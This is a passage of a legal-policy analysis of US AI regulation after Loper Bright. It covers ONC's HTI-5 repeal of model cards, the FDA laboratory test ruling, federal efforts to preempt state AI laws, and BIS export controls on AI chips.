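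Comments clearly changed other parts of HTI-5. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, notes that the final rule was much narrower than the overhaul ONC had proposed. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software makers, thanked the office for postponing changes to the rules on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to patients' records. Comments did not change the outcome on model cards, although Nonalgorithmic found that a large majority of them opposed removing the cards.

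ONC replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Some commenters had already pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, so low use by clinicians shows little about the cards' value. This is the best argument against the repeal. ONC could have kept the disclosures for those staff and dropped the requirement to display them to clinicians. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency for failing to consider a middle option of this kind.

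The reference to the FDA is also weak, because many decision support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The economic analysis is weak because the proposal counted developers' savings but expected no costs beyond the time people spent reading it, leaving out whatever hospitals lose when the information disappears. The estimated savings rose slightly, from $1.53 billion to $1.55 billion, after ONC decided to keep 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove. Updated prices may explain part of the increase, but it suggests that removing those criteria would have saved little.

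Even so, the repeal would probably survive a lawsuit. No statute requires model cards, ONC took comments and gave reasons, and after *Seven County* a judge should be slow to second-guess which details a certification program requires. A future administration could restore the cards under the same statute, again with notice and comment. Until then, hospitals that want the information have to ask for it in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends copying the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement. Large hospital systems can probably insist on that, but small rural hospitals have much less bargaining power.

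### The civil rights rule on decision tools

Section 92.210 of HHS's civil rights regulations (45 CFR 92.210) prohibits covered hospitals, clinics and insurers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of a "patient care decision support tool". The term includes anything from an AI model to a paper flowchart that supports clinical decisions. The section is part of a May 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Since May 1, 2025, covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

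The HTI-1 disclosures helped hospitals find out whether a predictive tool used race, sex or age as an input. Once HTI-5 takes effect, software suppliers will no longer have a federal duty to disclose this, but hospitals will still have a duty to find out.

Opponents of the 2024 civil rights rule have sued mainly over gender identity. In July 2024, a federal judge in Mississippi suspended the rule nationwide to the extent that it treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination, and vacated that part in October 2025. The decision left the rest of section 92.210 in effect, including its application to race, age and disability. ONC still cited the rule as a safeguard in October 2026.

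Section 92.210 may be weakly enforced. When an algorithm treats groups unequally, usually no one intended it, and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone. If HHS later repealed section 92.210, the repeal would not make HTI-5 unlawful, because courts judge a rule on the record at the time of the decision. But it would remove one of the three main reasons for dropping the model cards and strengthen any petition asking ONC to bring them back.

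### The FDA's rule on laboratory tests

Laboratory-developed tests are tests that a single laboratory designs and runs, such as a hospital's own genetic panel for cancer. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell most kinds of test kits to laboratories. For decades the FDA maintained that laboratory-developed tests were medical devices too but generally chose not to enforce the rules against them. In May 2024, after notice and comment, it issued a rule that would have ended this leniency in five stages over four years.

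Two groups of plaintiffs, including the American Clinical Laboratory Association, sued in Texas over whether a test of this kind is a "device" under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article with a medical purpose. The FDA argued that a test is a system of chemicals, instruments and instructions, and is a device whether a manufacturer or a laboratory puts it together. The laboratories replied that the chemicals and instruments are devices but that a test is a service trained staff perform for a doctor.

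Judge Sean Jordan ruled for the laboratories on March 31, 2025. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) reports that he relied on Loper Bright, held that the FDA had no power to regulate these tests as devices, and vacated the entire rule. He read the words in the definition as referring to physical products. He also compared the Act with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which set up a separate system for supervising laboratories under Medicare's administrators. McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* (2025) stresses that he exercised his own judgment on these legal questions. Under Chevron, the FDA would have had a fair chance of persuading him that "contrivance" or "similar" was ambiguous and its reading reasonable.

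The FDA's long-standing position did not help it much under *Skidmore* either. The agency first asserted authority over these tests in the 1990s, well over a decade after Congress wrote the modern definition of a device in 1976, and had rarely used that authority.

Jordan cited the FDA's own estimates that the rule would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories and cost the laboratories well over $1 billion a year. The FDA put the total cost over two decades at between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion, and estimated that the benefits to patients would be larger. Those benefits would have mattered if the dispute had been about whether the policy was reasonable, but an agency cannot justify a rule by its benefits if it lacks the statutory power to issue it.

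Faegre Drinker's *Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs) Do Not Qualify as 'Devices'* (2025) explains that the judge vacated the rule for everyone because the federal appeals court that covers Texas treats vacatur as the default remedy. Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust* notes that the ruling came weeks before the first compliance deadline. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old text of its regulation.

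The district court ruling against the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) matters for diagnostic software because much of it, like a laboratory's methods, is intangible. National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) argues that the ruling makes it easier to challenge FDA control of other "services". But a company that sells a program for reading X-rays would have trouble using the ruling. In the 2016 Cures Act, Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device, including some that support a doctor's decisions. The exclusions would have little purpose unless other medical software could be a device. Congress also withheld the decision support exclusion from software that analyzes medical images.

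A hospital that builds its own diagnostic model and runs it only on its own patients has a better argument. Like the laboratories, it sells no product, and its staff use the model while providing care. The FDA could answer that the Texas decision depended heavily on the separate law for laboratories, and that no similar law covers hospital software. It could add that the 2016 exclusions depend on what the software does and make no exception for software that hospitals write for themselves. The FDA seems to have the stronger argument on the text, but another judge would have to decide the question afresh, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, even though this one canceled the rule nationwide.

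### Repealing rules without comment

HTI-5 took ten months from proposal to final rule, which is fairly quick. In 2025 the White House looked for a way to avoid that delay for rules it considers unlawful. President Trump's Executive Order 14219, signed on February 19, gave agencies 60 days to identify several classes of suspect regulations. These included rules that rest on anything other than the "best reading" of a statute, a phrase from Loper Bright, and rules on matters of major significance that lack clear authorization from Congress. The order also directed agencies to give enforcement of such rules low priority.

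A presidential memorandum of April 9, 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, listed ten Supreme Court decisions, starting with Loper Bright, and told agencies to review their rules against them. Agencies were to repeal plainly unlawful rules without notice and comment where the APA's good cause exception allowed it. The memorandum argued that the exception would often apply because keeping an unlawful rule is "contrary to the public interest" and comments are "unnecessary" when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

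The second argument is sound when a court has already struck down the rule in question. For example, no comment could have changed the result when the FDA restored its old wording after the Texas ruling. The argument is much weaker when an agency decides for itself that a rule conflicts with a decision about something else. Loper Bright changed how courts read statutes but did not strike down any regulation, not even the one on herring monitors. People would often want to comment on whether a particular regulation matches the best reading of its statute.

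Most of the relevant court decisions are older than the memorandum, and they favor the objectors. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), federal energy regulators had revoked a gas-pricing rule without taking public comment, arguing among other things that the rule was defective from the start. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument because it would let any agency avoid the comment process by saying its own rule was defective. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court limited the "unnecessary" ground to routine changes of little consequence to industry and the public. It also held that the public interest ground applies only when the comment process itself would do harm, for instance by giving advance warning of a price control. The memorandum instead relies on harm from the old rule, which an agency can usually limit by not enforcing the rule while it takes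 comments.

Agencies can reduce the risk by repealing a rule through an interim final rule and then issuing a final one. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had followed two interim rules, because the interim rules had given the public the notice the APA requires. The Court did not decide whether the agencies had good cause to skip comments before issuing the interim rules. A repeal done this way may therefore be vulnerable until the final rule is issued, and safe afterward if the agency has answered the comments.

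In October 2025, the Transportation Department issued an interim rule ending the presumption, in a contracting program, that women and members of certain minority groups are disadvantaged. The department considered the presumption unconstitutional and accepted comments only after the rule took effect. It had a stronger case for doing so than most agencies would, because a federal court had already blocked the presumption for some contractors.

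The policy does not relax the duty to give reasons, and agencies may find that duty harder to meet as they automate rulemaking. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, July 2026) describes mounting concern that using AI in the deregulatory drive would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If a model summarizes thousands of comments and misses an important one, the agency is in the same position as the Environmental Protection Agency in *Ohio v. EPA*.

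ONC did not take the shortcut for HTI-5 because it had no legal defect to point to. It was repealing the model cards as burdensome and little used. HHS would be more tempted to take the shortcut if it wanted to remove section 92.210 quickly, perhaps by arguing that the Affordable Care Act forbids only intentional discrimination. But the Mississippi court vacated the rule only as far as it concerned gender identity, so HHS would be relying on its own reading of the statute for the rest. Hospital patients could object that they should have had the chance to dispute that reading.

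## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

An agency can repeal its own rules, as HHS did with the model cards, but not state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), led federal agencies to look for ways around that limit. By early December 2026 they had not overridden any state AI law, although Colorado had rewritten the one Trump criticized in the order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published a draft policy statement, and the Justice Department had backed lawsuits by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. No court had decided whether an existing federal statute lets an agency displace state AI laws.

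Loper Bright makes courts less likely to accept an agency's claim that an existing statute lets it override state AI laws. Opponents of regulation welcomed the decision because it stops agencies from stretching old statutes to control new industries, but it applies equally to an agency that stretches an old statute to stop states from regulating those industries.

### The tasks in the order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It binds federal agencies, not states. He argued that 50 sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models. His one example was Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought might force models to "produce false results". He wanted Congress to set a national standard and assigned the agencies tasks until it did.

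The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state AI laws and issue a notice barring states with listed laws from part of a federal broadband grant. By the same date, the FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state ones. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants, and two White House advisers had to draft legislation.

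Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January 2026. The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, and the FTC issued its draft on July 1, nearly four months late. Commerce missed its deadline, and Jenner & Block (2026), a law firm, noted in a May newsletter that the list had not appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, counts the order, the White House framework and the FTC's draft as the year's main federal attempts and does not mention a Commerce list or an FCC disclosure proceeding. Until Commerce publishes a list, the FCC's deadline does not start and the broadband condition applies to no states.

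### How an agency can displace state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication. Preemption is implied when Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room to add their own rules, or when a state law conflicts with federal law. The two conflict if nobody could obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

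An agency can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had told states how to depreciate telephone equipment when setting local rates. The Supreme Court sided with the states because an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power.

The agency must then use that power in a way that has the force of law, normally by issuing a rule after notice and comment. After losing *State Farm*, the Transportation Department wrote a new rule that let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints while they phased them in. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that this rule blocked a lawsuit under local law over a car without an airbag, because the lawsuit would have penalized a choice the department had deliberately left open. Finally, a judge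 has to agree that the state law and the federal rule conflict.

A policy statement fails at the middle step because it is not legally binding. The Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a drug-labeling rule that federal law preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight because the agency had not let the states comment on it and had reversed a long-standing position without a reasonable explanation.

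*Loper Bright* mainly affects the first step, deciding whether Congress gave the agency the power. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court applied Chevron even to an agency's view of the limits of its own authority, and accepted the FCC's claim that it could set deadlines for local governments deciding on cell towers. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has a power before they defer to how it uses that power. In 2024 he wrote the majority opinion in *Loper Bright*, which ended Chevron deference.

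### The FCC and the net neutrality ruling

The FCC's powers come mainly from the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress overhauled in 1996. The amended Act distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service carries information of the user's choosing without changing it, and the FCC can regulate its provider much as it regulated the old telephone companies. An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information", and the FCC has little power over it.

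The FCC classified internet access as an information service in 2002, a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service again in 2018 and a telecommunications service again in 2024. The classification determined whether the FCC could impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. Courts upheld the first three classifications under Chevron.

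The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order on January 2, 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. After Loper Bright, the judges no longer had to ask whether the FCC's reading of the law was permissible, and they held that internet providers offer only an information service. The FCC had argued that providers merely carry data and that websites supply the information. The judges answered that the Communications Act's definition covers anyone who offers a "capability" for retrieving information, which internet providers do even when somebody else stores it. They reached a similar result for mobile internet under a separate provision, and added that Loper Bright let them end the FCC's "vacillations".

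This is the closest precedent for the FCC's task under the order. The FCC's claim over AI is weaker than its claim over internet access was, because internet providers run wires and transmitters, while AI developers don't carry anyone's messages. A chatbot that people reach over the internet generates information on request, so if the Act covers it at all, it is probably an information service. A model that a hospital runs on its own computers is hardly a communications service.

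The FCC usually cannot stop states from regulating a service that it lacks the power to regulate itself. When it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2018, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down that ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the FCC had disclaimed the authority it needed to impose one. California's net neutrality law survived a challenge in 2022 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

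Some precedent supports the FCC. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states, held that Minnesota could not regulate a company's internet-based phone service because it was an information service and state regulation conflicted with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. The FCC could argue that state AI laws conflict with the same policy. But when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating counts as federal law that can override a state's. The argument also fits poorly with the task Trump set, since a federal disclosure standard would itself be regulation.

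Section 253 of the Act offers the FCC a narrower route. It tells the agency to preempt state requirements that effectively prevent a company from offering telecommunications service. That might cover a state rule on the software a phone company uses to run its network, but not a law on what the developer of a general-purpose model must publish. The FCC had raised the subject of state AI laws before the order, during an inquiry into obstacles to building networks. JD Supra's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* describes a letter sent in response by state attorneys general of both parties, who argued that states often receive the first complaints about harmful uses of AI and can act on them quickly.

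FCC Chairman Brendan Carr voted against the net neutrality rules as a commissioner in 2024. Those rules were struck down because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. If the FCC under Carr adopted an AI standard that displaced state law, it would have to defend the standard without that deference.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC (2026) invited comments until July 31 on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both commissioners who voted supported the draft.

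The draft reasons that AI companies promise consumers, in words or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. A company that steers its system toward an undisclosed ideological goal breaks that promise. A state law that requires such steering therefore requires deception, and section 5 impliedly preempts it. The main example is again Colorado, where a developer might adjust its model to avoid discriminatory results for fear of liability. The draft does not treat ordinary factual errors caused by the technology's limits as deception.

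States cannot require companies to break federal law, so the conclusion is sound if a state law does so. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital-rights groups that commented jointly, point out that the FTC has not identified such a law. The FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by explaining its system's aims prominently and persistently. A developer could therefore obey both state and federal law by adjusting its model to reduce discrimination and disclosing that it has done so, unless the state prohibited the disclosure.

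Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) sketches a better argument for the FTC, based on obstacle preemption. Even if a developer could comply with both federal and state law, a state might make undisclosed distortion more likely by pressing developers to change outputs in ways that are difficult to explain fully. Under this argument, the FTC would not need to find a state law that expressly requires deception. It would still need to identify a purpose that Congress put into the FTC Act, and section 5 contains nothing about how AI systems should balance accuracy against other goals. The Supreme Court also held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that a state law does not become invalid just because it might upset federal enforcement priorities, and a policy statement is largely a list of such priorities.

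The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed the states' main reply on behalf of 21 attorneys general. They wrote that only Congress or the courts can decide that section 5 preempts a state law, and that states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it since section 5's early days. They also disputed the assumption that adjusting a model makes it less accurate. Developers already train models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction, and the federal government delayed the release of some models because they could find security flaws. An employer who buys a hiring tool presumably expects it to comply with discrimination law, so a developer that ignored the law would be more likely to mislead the employer.

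The FTC has tried to override state laws before and lost. In 1989, after years of proceedings, it issued a rule declaring certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair practices. The federal appeals court in Washington vacated the rule in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990). Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the court held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a person. The FTC could distinguish that case because its AI draft threatens companies rather than state governments. But the draft has much the same purpose as the 1989 rule and, unlike the rule, lacks the force of law.

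The digital-rights groups also compare the FTC to the FCC, which published internet principles in a 2005 policy statement and later tried to enforce them against Comcast, a cable company. The appeals court vacated the FCC's order in 2010 because a policy statement cannot give an agency power that Congress has not delegated. The groups invoke the major questions doctrine too, because the FTC would be using a general ban on deception to set a national policy for AI outputs. That objection is stronger here than it was against Commerce's reporting rule, which would not have affected state laws.

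They also have a First Amendment objection. To apply a federal accuracy standard, an official must judge the content of a system's answers, and the draft treats some goals, such as "equity", with particular suspicion. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect.

*Loper Bright* matters less to this dispute than to the FCC's. Even under *Chevron*, courts usually did not defer to informal statements, and the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's position in *Wyeth* fifteen years before it overruled *Chevron*. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, notes that the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2017, during Trump's first term, against using guidance to bind outsiders, including state governments.

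A final statement could still influence companies. A state probably could not sue over it, because such guidance is rarely final agency action. But a company facing a state penalty could cite it in its defense, and a cautious developer might hesitate to adjust a model to comply with a state law. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy group in Washington, argues that the threat of federal enforcement is meant to discourage compliance with state laws. The FTC had not issued a final version by the end of November, and a later commission could easily withdraw one.

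### The lawsuits

The Justice Department has avoided the agencies' preemption theories in the case where its arguments are best documented. xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department argues that the law forces developers to prevent unintentional differences between groups, which may require them to consider race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought the motion was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

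This claim does not depend on an agency or a federal AI statute, so Loper Bright does not affect it. The same is true of another ground mentioned in the order, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That ground has a serious weakness, since a state law is not invalid merely because companies elsewhere have to change their products to sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

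No judge ruled on the merits of the Colorado case. On April 27 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines and told xAI to request an injunction after the state had adopted regulations or a new law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The law requires developers to supply documentation and companies that use the technology to notify the people affected. It also allocates fault between developers and those companies in lawsuits under existing discrimination law.

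EPIC complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements, so the pressure on Colorado may have achieved more than any legal ruling. It is hard to tell how much the federal government contributed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis released proposed language in March, before xAI sued. The order had been in force for three months by then, but efforts to amend the original law began before the order.

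The department also backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota, which has so far failed to block the state's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of real people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argues that it violates the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an emergency order on July 31 because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes his finding that the state has an interest in "curbing the generation of those images". xAI has appealed. It also has a First Amendment case before the Ninth Circuit over a California law on training data, in which the Knight First Amendment Institute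 at Columbia University has filed a brief supporting the state.

These rulings give little guidance on whether other state AI laws are valid. Both Minnesota decisions were based largely on timing, and neither concerned a federal agency's power to preempt state law.

The Justice Department formed a second AI group in November 2026. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is separate from challenging state laws.

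### Conditions on federal grants

The broadband condition avoids preemption because a state could keep its AI law and give up the money. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021, with about $42 billion to extend internet service to places without it. The administration reduced construction costs, leaving roughly half of the money for other uses. The order makes listed states ineligible for these "non-deployment funds", but only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

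That qualification matters because Congress wrote the program's terms. The statute lists permitted uses, including connecting schools and libraries, mapping, and helping people buy devices. Commerce can approve other uses that serve the program's goals, and must find that a state's proposed use of the money is in the public interest. Commerce would probably rely on the public interest requirement, which is broad, and after *Seven County* a judge would defer to many decisions under it. But the requirement concerns the use of the money, and a state's regulation of hiring software doesn't make its plan to connect libraries any worse. A judge decides without deference whether Commerce can consider an unrelated state law, because that question concerns the limits of Commerce's power.

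The states would have trouble bringing that argument under the APA. For this program, Congress exempted Commerce's decisions from the APA and required challenges to go to one federal trial court, which can overturn a decision only for fraud, bias or similar misconduct. A state would therefore probably rely on the Constitution, or on an ultra vires claim, which is hard to win after *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

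The constitutional argument looks better for the states. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but it must state them clearly enough for states to understand what they are accepting, and the Supreme Court requires the conditions to have some relation to the purpose of the spending. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because young people drove across state lines to drink. The 2021 statute does not mention AI, and states planned their broadband programs before Trump issued the order. He evidently anticipated the objection that state AI laws are unrelated to broadband funding, since he told Commerce to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects. A state could answer that a rule on automated hiring does not prevent broadband construction.

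Coercion is a weaker objection. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which was over 10% of a typical state's budget. The remaining broadband money is much smaller.

Courts have split over conditions that the executive branch adds to federal grants on its own. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department required cities to cooperate with immigration officials to receive police grants. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2019 that no statute authorized the requirements. The appeals court in New York upheld the same requirements a year later, relying on provisions of the grant statute. Loper Bright does not settle that disagreement.

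For other grants, the order asks agencies whether they can require states to refrain from enacting AI laws that conflict with federal policy, or to promise not to enforce such laws while receiving the money. These programs are usually subject to the APA, so an agency would have to explain why a condition on AI makes sense for, say, a road safety grant. States would also need to choose the right court. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), an emergency ruling, the Supreme Court indicated that claims over canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly hears disputes about money, but left a challenge to the policy behind the cancellations in a federal district court. A state therefore has a better chance of getting a general condition set aside if it sues before losing a grant.

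### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle most of these disputes by preempting state laws itself, but it has refused twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to put preemption in the annual defense bill, but Republican leaders dropped it in early December, days before Trump signed the order. These refusals could hurt the agencies in court, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program against the Environmental Protection Agency.

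The leading bill at the end of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws of general application, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and states' control over their own purchasing. In November Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill.

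## Export controls on AI chips

Federal agencies have struggled to find a legal basis for overriding state AI laws, but the Commerce Department has much clearer power over exports of AI chips. Congress has exempted the use of that power from most of the APA. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later it said it would drop the system, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it while imposing new controls. BIS did not have to take public comments before any of these steps, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

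### What section 4821 switches off

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President and the Commerce Secretary require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology that could harm national security or foreign policy. It also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Act from most sections of the APA, including section 553, on notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706, on judicial review. The Supreme Court based Loper Bright on one of those judicial review sections.

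The exemption does not cover section 552, so BIS must still publish its rules in the *Federal Register* and answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), two exceptions also preserve formal hearings before Commerce imposes civil penalties or takes away a company's right to export. The President must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the reasons before amending the export regulations, but the public has no right to advance notice.

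This arrangement predates the 2018 Act. The National Academies describe a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which no other major export control statute shared. That law lapsed repeatedly, and presidents kept its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Because the emergency statute has no exemption, the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, found that exporters could bring APA claims during a lapse. The 2018 Act is permanent, so exporters can no longer rely on a lapse to bring such claims.

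Even without section 4821, Commerce might be able to skip the comment process under the APA's general exception for foreign affairs. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that controlling the movement of goods and technology across the border was a foreign affairs function. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that judges would decide for themselves whether it was, and a former official expected little effect on export rules, which already had their own exemption. The general exception is narrower than section 4821 because it leaves judicial review in place. Donohue (2026) points out in *The National Security Administrative State* that far more agencies deal with national security now than when Congress wrote the APA's exceptions in 1946.

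### The claims that remain

Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court assumes that Congress lets courts hear them unless it clearly states otherwise. Challengers have had little success with such claims so far. FedEx argued that BIS violated due process by penalizing it for customers' illegal shipments that it did not know about. A trial judge dismissed the claim because the policy had a rational purpose, and FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling. A foreign buyer with no presence in the United States may have no due process rights to assert.

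The other possibility is an ultra vires claim. FedEx brought one too, after paying $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped send aircraft parts to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. BIS alleged that the company's software flagged a recipient only when the name exactly matched one on the government's list. FedEx argued that nobody can "aid and abet" a violation without knowing about it.

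In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat FedEx's claim like an ordinary APA case. The court required a plaintiff to show that the agency had plainly violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, not just made a legal mistake. It called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning one unlikely to succeed. FedEx lost because the statute requires willfulness for criminal penalties but mentions no state of mind for civil ones. The court added that it owed the government further deference because the statute concerns national security.

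Eleven days later the same court decided the case that best shows how much this standard matters. Citing forced labor, Commerce had put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List. Foreign parties on the list generally cannot receive American exports without a license. The section of the Act that creates the list refers to weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure, while human rights appear only in a separate statement of policy. Changji argued that Congress had therefore left human rights out of the list's purposes.

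The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) rejected the argument because another provision lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act unless the law prohibits it, and nothing in the Act prohibited a human rights listing. The judges accepted that Changji's rules of interpretation might settle a close case, but a close case is not a clear prohibition. They also refused to examine whether Commerce had evidence of forced labor, since that would recreate the review Congress had removed. Changji would have had a fair chance on the text under *Loper Bright*, but it had almost none under ultra vires review. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* has since confirmed that ultra vires claims are narrow.

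### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the *Federal Register* on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The interim final rule took effect on January 13, but BIS did not require compliance until May 15, the day comments were due. BIS explained the delay by citing the Act's policy that export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

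The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement according to the destination. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarizes the three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the restrictions. Countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips. About 120 other countries faced caps on how many they could buy.

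BIS measured the caps in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. Most countries in the middle tier could receive about 790 million units through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could build beyond the country caps if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power at home or in allied countries. They could place no more than 7% of that power in any one country in the middle tier, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

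The rule also controlled AI model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, the same threshold as in Commerce's abandoned reporting proposal. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could generally move their own weights abroad without a license if they met security conditions. BIS would normally have refused a license for anyone else. It justified the controls by citing intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

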